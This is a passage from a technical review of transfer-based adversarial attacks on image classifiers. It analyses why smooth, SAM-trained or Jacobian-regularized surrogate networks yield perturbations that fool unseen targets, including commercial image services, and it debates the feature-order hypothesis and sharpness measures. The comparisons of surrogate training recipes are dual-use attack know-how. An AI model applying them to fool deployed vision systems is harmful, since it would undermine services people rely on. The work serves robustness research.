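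In theory, smoothness can also help the defender. *TRS* also proves an upper bound on transfer, which smoothness lowers, so two smooth networks with nearly perpendicular gradients are guaranteed to share few adversarial examples. Yang and colleagues used this to defend a group of networks by training them to be smooth and have dissimilar gradients. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) also adapts the upper bound for defenders, with a separate smoothness value for each network. Whether gradient agreement at the clean image is high or low, it better predicts what happens further away when the networks are smooth.

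### Slight adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues start from a puzzle that Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon raised in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021). Adversarial training makes a network a better surrogate when the perturbations are tiny, but a worse one when they are larger. If only robust features mattered, larger perturbations should keep helping.

Their explanation is that the two properties change at different rates. Adversarial training minimizes the worst loss near each image, which is the ordinary loss plus the amount by which a perturbation can raise it. If the image sits at a local minimum of the loss, that extra amount is about

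$$\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\left(\nabla_x^2L\right)\epsilon^2,$$

so training penalizes curvature, and doubling the training budget makes the penalty four times as large. Real images are rarely at an exact minimum, and elsewhere the size of the gradient matters too, but the measurements agree with the prediction. As the training budget grew, the largest eigenvalue fell steeply at first and then levelled off, while gradient similarity kept falling gradually. Transfer improves while the gains in smoothness are large and gets worse once they run out. Attacks on commercial image services also worked better after training with a small budget than after training with a large one.

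Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by robustness and found that the ranking correlated only weakly (between −0.5 and 0.5) with how well attacks generated on those networks transferred. The correlations could be weak because transfer first improves and then worsens as robustness increases, or because the two are unrelated.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training reduces similarity because adversarial images differ from natural ones, so the surrogate learns from different data than the target does. To test this, they trained surrogates with four common ways of altering the training data. Cutout blanks out part of an image, Mixup blends two images and their labels, Cutmix pastes part of one image into another, and label smoothing gives some of each label's probability to the other classes. All four lowered the average cosine with a VGG16 target, from 0.141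 to 0.103 for Cutout and to between 0.035 and 0.047 for the others. The strongest Cutmix setting reduced attack success against VGG16 at 4/255 from 42.3% to 10.8%, even though the surrogate's accuracy on clean images rose from 94.4% to 95.9%.

Label smoothing made surrogates smoother on both datasets, yet they transferred worse than ordinary ones. This supports the claim that smoothness alone isn't enough for good transfer. But label smoothing also shrinks gradients, so the eigenvalue may overestimate how much smoother these surrogates are.

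High gradient similarity isn't enough for attacks to transfer well either. When the target was a VGG16 trained with Mixup, a Mixup surrogate's gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.160 with the target's, about four times the ordinary surrogate's 0.038. But its attacks succeeded only 54.4% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the ordinary surrogate. Mixup mostly made CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth, which could explain the result.

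### Four gradient penalties

An attacker can't directly train for agreement with an unknown target, but can train for smoothness. Zhang and colleagues tried four methods that penalize gradients during training without altering the data. Two work on the image and two on the weights:

- Input-gradient regularization adds $\lambda\|\nabla_xL\|_2$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.
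- Jacobian regularization adds $\lambda\|\nabla_xz\|_F$, where $z$ is the list of raw scores that the network gives to the classes.
- Explicit gradient regularization adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\nabla_wL\|_2^2$, which penalizes the gradient with respect to the weights.
- SAM minimizes the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights.

The first two penalties are closely related. If $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

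$$\nabla_xL=\sum_ip_i\nabla_xz_i-\nabla_xz_y.$$

Shrinking the gradients of all the scores therefore shrinks the gradient of the loss, but the reverse need not hold. With two classes, a network that gives the true class a probability of 99% has a loss gradient only 1% as long as the difference between the two score gradients. The network can lower the penalty on the loss gradient by becoming more confident, without lowering the penalty on the score gradients.

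All four methods generally made surrogates smoother, and the two that work on the image were much more effective, especially on CIFAR-10. Earlier theory had suggested that a penalty on the weights also smooths the loss with respect to the image. Zhang and colleagues found this effect, but it was small and unstable.

The next table gives success rates (%), each averaged over four targets. The CIFAR-10 surrogate is a ResNet18 trained from scratch. The other surrogate is a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

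| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | ImageNette, 4/255 | ImageNette, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2 | 11.3 | 27.1 |
| Input-gradient | 59.5 | 22.7 | 67.9 |
| Jacobian | 74.2 | 26.5 | 69.8 |
| Explicit gradient | 58.6 | 13.2 | 31.4 |
| SAM | 75.9 | 19.5 | 52.1 |
| SAM and input-gradient | 61.7 | 28.6 | 78.1 |
| SAM and Jacobian | 81.0 | 33.0 | 77.3 |

SAM surrogates transferred better than input-gradient-regularized ones in 11 of 12 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and worse in 11 of 12 on ImageNette, where each comparison is one target at one perturbation budget. The input-gradient surrogate is smoother on both datasets, so smoothness alone can't explain which transfers better. The CIFAR-10 result also conflicts with Demontis and colleagues' conclusion that simpler surrogates are better, since a smoother loss should have fewer local maxima and so count as simpler.

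Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the methods' different effects on similarity, but the set-up may also have contributed. In the ImageNette comparison they used a SAM radius of 0.2, the smallest of the five values they tried (the largest was 3). Gubri and colleagues found that radii well above the usual one work best for transfer, so SAM might have done better on ImageNette with a larger radius. The two experiments also differ in architecture and in whether training started from scratch.

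### SAM and gradient similarity

SAM's advantage on CIFAR-10 seems to come from gradient similarity. The table gives each ResNet18 surrogate's average gradient cosine similarity with an ordinary VGG16 target and its success rate (%) against that target.

| Surrogate training | Cosine | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 42.3 | 71.4 |
| Input-gradient | 0.139 | 55.6 | 93.2 |
| Jacobian | 0.185 | 65.8 | 91.3 |
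| Explicit gradient | 0.153 | 52.5 | 87.1 |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3 | 94.1 |
| SAM and input-gradient | 0.153 | 58.2 | 95.5 |
| SAM and Jacobian | 0.219 | 70.1 | 96.6 |

Input-gradient regularization leaves the cosine almost unchanged but adds 13 points at 4/255 and 22 at 8/255, which is good evidence that smoothness helps on its own. SAM is less smooth, but its cosine is about 40% higher than the standard surrogate's, and it performs even better.

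Zhang and colleagues also compared surrogates of the same architecture with each other. Compared with standard training, only SAM improved gradient agreement with networks trained by every other method. With VGG16 targets, both SAM and Jacobian regularization improved the cosine similarity for all six kinds of target tested: one trained normally, one trained adversarially and four trained on altered data. SAM's gains were larger for every target except the adversarially trained one, but some were tiny, such as 0.007 for a Cutmix target.

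Zhang and colleagues use Bayesian learning to explain SAM's agreement with other networks. *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes* (2022), by Thomas Möllenhoff and Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan, starts from the Bayesian objective, which averages the loss over a distribution of weights. It replaces the average loss with a simpler function that never exceeds it (its convex lower bound) and shows that minimizing the result can recover SAM's solution, with SAM's radius acting as the width of the distribution. From this, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that one SAM network represents a set of networks, so attacking it is somewhat like attacking the set.

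A simple calculation shows how large an effect this could have. Suppose that every pair of ordinary networks had a cosine of $c$. The average of $M$ of their gradients, each scaled to length 1, would then have a cosine with a new network's gradient of

$$\frac{c\sqrt M}{\sqrt{1+(M-1)c}}.$$

With $c=0.141$, this is 0.187 for two networks and 0.216 for three, approaching 0.375 as the number grows. SAM's 0.196 would make it equivalent to two or three networks. The comparison is rough because networks of the same architecture probably agree with each other more than with VGG16, which would make averaging them less useful. Zhang and colleagues call their interpretation speculative and did not compare SAM's gradients with those of a set of sampled networks.

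### Combining SAM with Jacobian regularization

If SAM is better for gradient similarity and input regularization is better for smoothness, combining them should improve both. Against a ResNet50 target on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, attacks succeeded 83.1% of the time with a surrogate trained using both SAM and Jacobian regularization, compared with 76.1% for SAM alone, 74.2% for Jacobian regularization alone and 54.3% for standard training. Improving the attack instead of the surrogate helped far less, with momentum raising the standard surrogate's success rate to only 58.4%. The combined surrogate was also slightly more accurate on clean images than the standard one (95.2% vs. 94.4%).

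Combining SAM with input-gradient regularization works less reliably. It gives the best average on ImageNette at 8/255, but on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 it averages 61.7%, 14 points below SAM alone. This may be because adding the input-gradient penalty removes most of SAM's gain in cosine similarity, whereas adding the Jacobian penalty increases that gain.

An attacker who can't see the target can't measure these cosines, so Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring agreement among the attacker's own networks instead. They argue that angles obey the triangle inequality, so if two networks' gradients are each close in angle to a third's, they must be close to each other. But a cosine of 0.141 corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees, and two such angles guarantee only that the third is at most 164 degrees, so the gradients could still point in nearly opposite directions. The measurements with VGG16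 support this approach better, since the methods that agreed well with other networks of the same architecture mostly agreed well with VGG16 too.

### How much the two properties explain

Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly smoothness and similarity each correlated with transfer success rates across their surrogates, separately for each target and perturbation budget. A linear regression on both properties accounted for 77% to 92% of the variance in success rates on CIFAR-10 and 69% to 85% on ImageNette. Adding the surrogate's accuracy and the attack's success rate on the surrogate raised these figures by at most five percentage points.

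Accuracy may matter more than this suggests. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the surrogates fairly accurate and used an attack that usually fooled them, so neither accuracy nor the attack's success on the surrogates could vary much. Many of the surrogates were also trained with the same method at different strengths, so they are not fully independent observations.

How strongly each property correlates with attack success depends on the perturbation budget. Against ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the correlation from 0.54 to 0.75 for smoothness and reduced it from 0.91 to 0.76 for similarity. This makes sense because a small perturbation stays where the gradient has barely changed, so the initial direction matters most, while a larger one gives the gradient more room to change. The pattern is weaker on ImageNette, where the correlation for similarity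 against DenseNet121 stayed at about 0.85.

It also fits the results for slight adversarial training. Against DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained surrogate in the main comparison did worse than the standard one at 4/255 (65.3% compared with 70.7%), but both reached 98.6% at 16/255. An attacker choosing a surrogate should therefore give more weight to smoothness, relative to similarity, when the budget is larger.

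Calculus partly explains why gradient similarity correlates so strongly with transfer at small budgets. For a very small step along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by the length of the step times the length of the target's gradient times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Any training method that improves transfer at a small enough budget must therefore do so largely by making the surrogate's gradients agree better with the target's, whether through flatter minima, different features or a wider sample of weights.

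## Do early checkpoints really favour robust features?

According to the feature-order hypothesis, early checkpoints are better surrogates because they rely mostly on robust features, while fully trained networks also rely on brittle ones. Gubri and colleagues tested this on networks whose training data contained mainly one kind of feature. The hypothesis was wrong in every case where it predicted that longer training would help the attacker. Some of those cases are weak tests, but the best one is strong evidence against the hypothesis.

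### Four altered versions of CIFAR-10

All the altered data come from Ilyas and colleagues. For the robust set, they matched an adversarially trained network's internal activations, $g(x)$, for each training image $x$ by adjusting an unrelated starting image to solve

$$\min_{x_r}\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2,$$

They chose the starting image without regard to the label of $x$, so whatever remains of it should not help predict that label. This assumes that the adjustment leaves unchanged every feature the network doesn't use, which they could not guarantee.

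Standard training on the robust set produces a network that resists attacks fairly well, so most of the brittle features seem to be gone. The network is also less accurate. In *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, Zuowen Wang and Leo Horne report 84.8% accuracy for a ResNet-50 trained on this set, compared with 94.8% for one trained on the original images.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one. The resulting images mostly look like the starting images, and a network trained on them is accurate but has almost no robustness. They call these images the non-robust set, but "control set" is a safer name because the images contain whatever features a standard network uses.

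The other two sets are relabelled adversarial images. The new class is random in one version and follows a fixed rule in the other, such as airplane to car and car to bird. In the fixed version, an image labelled "car" has the non-robust features of a car and the robust features of an airplane. A network can learn from both kinds of feature, but only the non-robust ones help it on ordinary test images, where it gets 43.7% right. In the random version, the perturbations also add a trace of the new class's robust features, and the fixed rule guards against this effect.

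### Six comparisons

Gubri and colleagues trained ResNet-50 surrogates on the robust set and the control set and used them to attack ten ordinary targets. They then used an ordinary surrogate to attack four ResNet-50 targets, each trained on a different altered set.

If the hypothesis is right, training an ordinary surrogate for longer should improve its attacks on targets that use only non-robust features and weaken its attacks on targets that use only robust features. Suppose robust features account for 70% of the surrogate's attack at epoch 54 and 40% at epoch 150. The share from non-robust features then grows from 30% to 60%, and a target that uses only non-robust features is affected only by that share.

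| Surrogate's data | Target's data | Budget | Predicted after the early peak | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Ordinary | 4/255 | Falls | Falls |
| Control | Ordinary | 4/255 | Rises | Falls |
| Ordinary | Robust | 16/255 | Falls | Falls |
| Ordinary | Control | 2/255 | Rises | Falls |
| Ordinary | Relabelled, random | 1/255 | Rises | Falls |
| Ordinary | Relabelled, fixed | 1/255 | Rises | Falls |

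With both altered surrogates, attack success against each of the ten targets peaked around epochs 50 and 100 and then declined. The learning rate drops at those epochs, so the peaks followed the training schedule regardless of which features the data contained. With the ordinary surrogate, the same early epoch was best against all four altered targets.

Gubri and colleagues conclude that an early network resembles both kinds of target more than a finished one does. They write in one place that they invalidate the hypothesis and in another that they "tend to refute" it. The milder wording is closer to what the experiments support.

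### How well the altered sets separate the features

The two comparisons that use the control set are weak evidence because, as Benz and colleagues noted, the set contains both robust and non-robust features. It probably contains few robust features, since networks trained on it have very little robustness, but an early checkpoint might still depend on those few.

A surrogate trained on relabelled images would have been a cleaner test. Gubri and colleagues left those out because training was unstable, and they had to halve the starting learning rate even for the control set. Wang and Horne also had trouble, and could not match the published accuracy on non-robust data even after a careful search over training settings. Benz and colleagues' ResNet18 took about 25 epochs to begin learning from the random version. Its gradients became more stable under small image changes during those epochs,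 then much less stable once it began to learn. An early checkpoint from such a run isn't really comparable to one from ordinary training.

The relabelled targets are a much better test, especially the fixed version. A network trained on that set learns to associate a car's robust features with "bird" and only its non-robust features with "car". Weakening the robust features in an ordinary photograph of a car would, if anything, help the network classify it correctly. If early checkpoints mainly attacked robust features, they should have been especially bad against this target, yet an early checkpoint did best.

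The small attack budget strengthens the point. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 0.22, which is within the 0.25 that Benz and colleagues use to measure robustness. Features that are robust at 0.25 stay useful under such a change, so the attack must have worked mostly through non-robust features, and the early checkpoint was better at attacking those too.

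One limitation is the choice of images. Gubri and colleagues normally attack only images that every target classifies correctly. If they did so here, the fixed-version target alone would have excluded more than half of the test set, probably leaving the images with the strongest non-robust features.

### Transfer as a measure of similarity

The inference from better transfer to more similar features is less well supported than the experimental results themselves. Unlike similarity, transfer often works in only one direction. For example, an adversarially trained network can be an excellent surrogate for attacking ordinary networks and still resist attacks crafted on those networks. Transfer also depends on properties of the surrogate unrelated to the target's features, such as how quickly the surrogate's gradient changes as the image changes.

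A general loss of quality in the surrogate could hide a real shift towards non-robust features. Suppose success is the product of the surrogate's general quality and its match with the target. If quality falls from 1.0 to 0.6 during training while the match with a non-robust target rises from 0.5 to 0.7, success still falls, from 0.50 to 0.42. The falling curves are compatible with the surrogate learning robust features first, but in that case the finished surrogate is worse because its general quality dropped, not because of the order in which it learned features.

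Comparing the sizes of the declines would help show whether the surrogate is shifting towards non-robust features. If it is, its success should fall less against the relabelled targets than against the robust one. The published curves can't be compared this way because their budgets range from 1/255 to 16/255, but running every target at several budgets would easily fix that. Targeted attacks, which try to make the target predict a particular wrong class, would also be a stricter test of shared features, since they work only if the two networks use a feature in the same way.

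Declining gradient stability may not fully explain the general loss of quality. Benz and colleagues found that a ResNet18 trained on the robust set had very stable gradients, with a LIGS above 0.9, but Gubri and colleagues' surrogate trained on the same data got worse late in training. So transfer can apparently decline without a collapse in gradient stability. However, the two surrogates had different architectures, and a fall in LIGS from 0.99 to 0.91 might still affect a fifty-step attack.

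### Degrees of brittleness

In the work discussed here, defenders of the hypothesis have not directly answered these experiments. Their best reply is probably their earlier point that the most brittle features hurt transfer. If no target shares those features, attacks should get worse against every target, including those trained on non-robust features, and all six curves fit this version of the hypothesis.

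This is a different hypothesis, however, because it says that transfer depends on whether other networks share a feature, regardless of whether the feature is robust. Gubri and colleagues make a similar argument about fully trained networks, whose representations they consider too specific.

There is also little direct evidence that networks become more brittle late in training. Wang and Horne trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and attacked it at regular intervals with PGD. They counted only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so that early misclassifications would not count as successful attacks. The attack's success rate rose slightly while accuracy climbed from 60% to 80%, then fluctuated around a constant level. The learning rate drops at about epochs 51 and 77 apparently had no lasting effect. Attacks that rotated or shifted the image worked about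 equally well throughout training.

Their conclusions are slightly inconsistent. They say in the introduction that networks use both kinds of feature from the beginning, but in the results section that heavier use of non-robust features starts at a certain stage. On either reading, the change comes early. They list perturbation budgets as small as 1/255, where a growing number of very brittle features ought to show up, and mention no late rise. The network may still have replaced some brittle features with others that fewer networks share.

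The defenders' evidence for the order itself is unaffected, because their experiment with conflicting features doesn't depend on transfer.

### What a network learns when the learning rate falls

If brittle features arrive when the learning rate drops, it is odd that transfer jumps at the same moment. Li, Wei and Ma (2020), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, studied what a network learns at that point. They consider two kinds of pattern:

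- A simple but noisy pattern, which a linear rule can fit but which takes many examples to learn well.
- An intricate but clean pattern, which comes in only a few versions. A few examples are enough to learn it, but no linear rule can.

In their illustration, 20% of the training examples contain only the simple pattern, 20% only the intricate one, and 60% both. With a large initial learning rate, a two-layer network learns the simple pattern first, from 80% of the data, and learns the intricate one only after the rate drops. With a small rate from the start, it memorizes the intricate pattern immediately. Examples that contain both patterns then contribute little to learning the simple one, so the network effectively learns it from only 20% of the data.

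The network learns the intricate pattern later because the pattern depends on a precise combination of active units, which noisy updates keep disrupting while the learning rate is high.

Li and colleagues also tested the idea on real images by adding a small, easily memorized patch to most of the CIFAR-10 training set. A wide ResNet with a large starting learning rate did not learn the patch until the rate dropped at epoch 30. With a small rate, the network learned the patch quickly and reached only 70% accuracy on images without it, compared with about 83% when trained with the same small rate on the full, unaltered dataset.

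They don't discuss adversarial attacks, but in their construction the intricate pattern is also the more brittle one. For images with $d$ dimensions, a change of length $d^{-3/4}$ is enough to turn one class's intricate pattern into the other's, while reversing the simple pattern takes at least $d^{-1/2}$. With $d=10{,}000$, those lengths are 0.001 and 0.01. Defenders of the feature-order hypothesis could use this to explain why a network might not learn brittle features until the learning rate drops. Similarly, Benz and colleagues report that a high starting rate, such as 0.5, gave more stable gradients early in training and less stable ones at the end.

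But the features learned at the drop probably help transfer rather than harm it, since transfer improves just then. The target has been through the same drop and has presumably learned many of the same features, so the surrogate gains features that the two share. This would also explain why an early checkpoint works well even against targets trained on non-robust features. The later decline would then come from what the network fits in the many epochs that follow, once it has learned most of what other networks also learn.

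### Theories that disagree about the order

In Tsilivis and Kempe's analysis, extremely wide networks learn robust features first, but other assumptions give the opposite result. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li prove that a small convolutional network learns mainly non-robust features.

They divide each image into patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature, such as a cat's ear, and most contain a weak, non-robust one that looks like noise. Early in training, the network's weight $A$ on a feature grows roughly according to

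$$A\leftarrow A+c\,A^2\sum_p\alpha_p^3,$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the feature's strength in patch $p$, and $c$ is a constant that includes the learning rate. In their simulation, one patch has a robust feature of strength 2 and fifteen have a non-robust feature of strength 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so the non-robust feature grows faster. Its lead compounds because growth depends on $A^2$, and once it has brought the loss close to zero, there is little gradient left to teach the network the robust feature.

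The result depends entirely on those strengths. If the robust patch had strength 3, its sum would be 27 and the robust feature would probably dominate. The theorem assumes that the non-robust sum is much larger, and no one can tell from a photograph whether it is.

They also tracked a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and report that it learned mostly non-robust features. But they measured this with images made the same way as the control set. If those images contain both kinds of feature, high accuracy on them doesn't show that the network relied on the non-robust ones. Benz and colleagues' conflicting labels are a better test of which features are learned first, and in that test the robust ones were. The order may well vary with the dataset, so it is a weak explanation for a pattern that appears on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

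### How SAM changes the timing

SAM surrogates transfer much better than SGD ones, possibly in part because SAM changes when the network learns each feature. In *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024) compare SAM with plain gradient descent in a two-layer convolutional network. Their data have a fast feature, which is strong but missing from some images, and a slow feature, which is weaker but always present. Both methods learn the fast feature first, but Nguyen and colleagues prove that the gap between the two features is smaller under SAM at every step early in training.

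A small calculation based on their model shows why. Suppose the network has learned the fast feature to a level of 0.2 and the slow one to 0.1, and that they grow at rates of $0.2^2=0.04$ and $0.5\times0.1^2=0.005$. SAM first moves the weights uphill, which undoes some of what the network has learned, mostly for the feature that is growing fastest. With a radius of 0.05, the levels fall to about 0.150 and 0.094. The growth rates at that point are 0.0226 and 0.0044, so SAM cuts the fast feature's growth by 43% and the slow feature's by only 12%.

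SAM's effect on surrogates is evidence against the simple version of the feature-order hypothesis. If networks learn non-robust features more slowly than robust ones, SAM makes them learn relatively more non-robust features early on, which should make the surrogate worse, but the surrogate gets much better.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a different reason to worry about late features: a network often overfits them, so what it learns does not work on new images. On this view, a feature that is useful to an attacker when the surrogate learns it early could be useless when learned late. SAM would help by making the surrogate start learning the slow features sooner.

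Applying this to surrogates takes some extrapolation. The theorems assume a small radius and learning rate and cover only early training, whereas the best surrogates use an unusually large radius and train to the last epoch. The proofs also do not establish whether fast features are robust.

### Whether flatness and features describe one process

The two accounts may describe the same change, one in terms of features and the other in terms of weights. In Li, Wei and Ma's theory, some patterns require a precise arrangement of weights, which a high learning rate would disrupt. If a network depends on precisely set weights, small changes to them raise its loss. This sensitivity is called sharpness, so learning such patterns could mean settling into a sharp region. SAM would hinder both by penalizing solutions that depend on exact weights.

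Measured sharpness falls when the learning rate drops, even though the network starts learning intricate patterns at that point, and rises only afterwards. The weights also move from the walls of the loss valley towards its floor, which might hide an early increase in sharpness, but nobody has separated the two effects. Every network may also learn some of the patterns that need precise weights, in which case sharpness from those patterns would not make attacks transfer less well.

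Nguyen and colleagues' training method could help separate the accounts. They train a network for a few epochs, use its outputs to split each class into two groups of images, duplicate the group with the higher loss, and restart training. This makes ordinary SGD learn slow features sooner without directly penalizing sharpness. It improved accuracy in their experiments, but they did not measure transfer. If an SGD surrogate trained this way transferred nearly as well as a SAM surrogate while remaining sharper, the timing of feature learning would explain most of SAM's advantage.

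## Does flatness cause transfer?

SAM is designed to reduce weight-space sharpness, and surrogates trained with it transfer far better than ordinary ones. Lower sharpness may not be the cause, because SAM also changes the surrogate's accuracy, its input smoothness and how well its gradients align with those of other networks, any of which could produce the gain. Flat weights alone are not enough, since the individual networks that LGV collects are flatter than the network they came from but mostly worse as surrogates.

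### Accuracy and weight decay

Gubri and colleagues checked two simpler explanations for the success of l-SAM, the version of SAM with an unusually large radius. One is that l-SAM produces a better classifier, which its lower ImageNet accuracy rules out. A ResNet-18 reaches 69.84% accuracy with SGD, 70.29% with ordinary SAM and 67.89% with l-SAM, and l-SAM lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%. On CIFAR-10, ordinary SAM gives a more accurate ResNet-50 than l-SAM (95.3% against 94.6%), but l-SAM gives the better surrogate.

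The control for accuracy is weaker for some variants of SAM. On CIFAR-10, AGSAM with a large radius reaches 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for SGD, so higher accuracy could explain a little of its gain in transfer.

l-SAM's lower ImageNet accuracy suggests that it may also improve transfer by fitting the training images less closely. Early checkpoints are also less accurate than finished networks, and they transfer better. Comparing l-SAM with an SGD surrogate stopped at the same training loss could test this explanation. A looser fit is unlikely to account for all of l-SAM's benefit, because early stopping helps far less than l-SAM on ImageNet.

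The other explanation is that any strong constraint on the weights would improve transfer. Gubri and colleagues trained ResNets of three sizes on CIFAR-10 with seven strengths of weight decay, from 0.000005 to 0.005. The ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 surrogates did best with 0.0005, the same value used for the targets, and stronger decay made transfer worse. The ResNet-18 did best with weaker decay, perhaps because a small network's weights must be less constrained to approximate larger networks.

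This shows that more regularization is not always better for transfer. It is weaker evidence about sharpness, because nobody measured how weight decay changed the sharpness of these surrogates. All the targets were also trained with a weight decay of 0.0005, so the experiment can't show whether that value is good in general or works because it matches the targets. And weight decay is an odd comparison for SAM in networks with batch normalization, where shrinking a layer's weights often leaves the network's output unchanged.

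### The rescaling objection

That last point is part of a broader problem with sharpness, which Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) describe in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Many different weight settings compute exactly the same function, and some are much sharper than others.

The smallest example has two weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input $x$ by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1. Half the squared error is

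$$L(w_1,w_2)=\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2.$$

The loss is zero wherever $w_1w_2=1$, and the Hessian there is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}w_2^2&1\\1&w_1^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{tr}(H)=w_1^2+w_2^2.$$

The trace is 2 at $(1,1)$ and 100.01 at $(10,\,0.1)$, so the second network is about fifty times as sharp as the first, even though both return every input unchanged. The ratio is the same for the largest eigenvalue, which equals the trace at both points because the other eigenvalue is zero. The worst rise in loss within a radius of 0.4 is also much larger at the second point, about 8 compared with about 0.2 at the first.

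The same trick works in real networks, by scaling one layer's weights up and the next layer's down. Dinh and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (which turn negative values into zero), rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian is non-zero. They extend the argument to deeper and convolutional networks. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't distinguish between minima either, because that volume is infinite at every minimum.

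A transfer attack uses only the surrogate's loss as a function of the image, so two surrogates that compute the same function produce the same perturbations and have the same success rate, even if their sharpness differs. Raw sharpness therefore can't determine how well a surrogate transfers. Flatness can matter only indirectly, if training for it tends to produce functions whose adversarial examples transfer.

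The objection doesn't rule out this tendency. Surrogates trained from similar starting weights with the same settings probably don't differ by arbitrary rescalings, so comparing their sharpness could still be informative.

But rescaling may also affect the evidence from ordinary training runs. If batch normalization follows a layer, halving that layer's weights leaves the output the same but multiplies their raw curvature by four. Gradient updates tend to make such weights larger, and weight decay makes them smaller. For gradients of a given size, dividing the learning rate by ten makes the growth a hundred times slower but the decay only ten times slower, so the weights start to shrink. Part of the slow climb in sharpness after each drop in the learning rate could therefore reflect smaller weights rather than anything the surrogate has learned. The sudden fall in sharpness at the drop itself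 is harder to explain this way.

### Scale-adjusted sharpness

The usual reply is to measure sharpness relative to the size of each weight, as *ASAM* does with its adaptive sharpness. In the element-by-element form, for a small radius $\rho$ and random moves, the average rise in loss is about

$$\frac{\rho^2}{2}\sum_iH_{ii}\,w_i^2.$$

In the two-weight example, the sum is $1\times1+1\times1=2$ at the first point and $0.01\times100+100\times0.01=2$ at the second. The adjusted measure therefore gives the two identical networks the same score, as it should.

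ASAM surrogates with a large radius transfer about as well as l-SAM ones, so the benefit of sharpness-aware training doesn't seem to depend on SAM's arbitrary choice of scale.

Adjusting for scale doesn't settle which measure is right. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, note that adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident the network is. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its class scores by a constant above 1 pushes both the loss and its sharpness towards zero. In a two-class network, this scaling doesn't affect I-FGSM because it changes only the length of the image gradient. One fix is to normalize the scores before measuring sharpness. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another measure that rescaling can't change, but notes that such measures can still differ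 in how well they track performance on new data.

### Sharpness and ordinary accuracy

The argument for flat surrogates draws on an older, disputed claim that networks at flat minima classify new images better. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this claim on several collections of networks, using sharpness measures adjusted for scale. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, sharpness was either uncorrelated with test error or negatively correlated with it, in which case flatter networks tended to have higher error.

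Their most relevant experiment used 200 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, SAM radii and kinds of data augmentation. Sharpness predicted test error well among networks trained with the same augmentation. Across all the networks, its rank correlation with test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalized the scores. Higher learning rates gave flatter networks, whether or not the higher rate was useful.

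This is another reason to give the training curves less weight than the comparison between SAM and SGD surrogates, which were trained with the same learning-rate schedule.

But SAM may have useful effects besides lowering sharpness. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied tiny networks on a simple task. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the label is the product of the first two values. For a two-layer network without bias terms (constants added before each unit), they proved that all the flattest solutions do well on new inputs if there is enough training data. With bias terms, some of the flattest solutions only memorize the training set and fail on every other input. SAM also failed to generalize with bias terms in their experiments.

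The surprising case was a network with a simplified form of layer normalization, which rescales the signals within each example. This network also has flat solutions that fail on new inputs, but SAM found ones that work. Sharpness can't explain why, because both kinds are equally flat.

None of these experiments measured transfer, and l-SAM shows that accuracy and transfer can move in opposite directions. A weak link between sharpness and accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a strong one between sharpness and transfer. However, Wen and colleagues show that SAM's success doesn't prove that flatness is responsible. One obvious alternative explanation is SAM's better gradient agreement with other networks, and penalties on the image gradient beat SAM on ImageNette without targeting the weights.

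### Flat weights and flat adversarial examples

Much of the literature on flatness and transfer is about flat adversarial examples, meaning perturbed images around which the surrogate's loss stays high.

The two-weight network shows that the loss's curvature in the input is separate from its flatness in the weights. The second derivative of its loss with respect to the input is $(w_1w_2)^2$, which is 1 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$, even though the loss is fifty times as sharp in the weights at the second point.

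Papers often blur the distinction between flatness in the model's parameters and flatness in the input image. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) defines flat maxima as regions where small changes to the model's parameters barely affect the loss, but its main examples are attacks that perturb the image.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* explains the analogy behind these attacks, in which optimizing a perturbation corresponds to training a model and trying the perturbation on unseen targets corresponds to testing the model. Since the perturbation corresponds to the weights, the analogy supports seeking a loss that is flat around the image, but it gives no reason to prefer a surrogate whose loss is flat around its weights.

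### Reverse adversarial perturbation

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022) built an attack on this idea in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*. Their method, RAP, looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that still works after a second perturbation $n$ has done its best to undo it:

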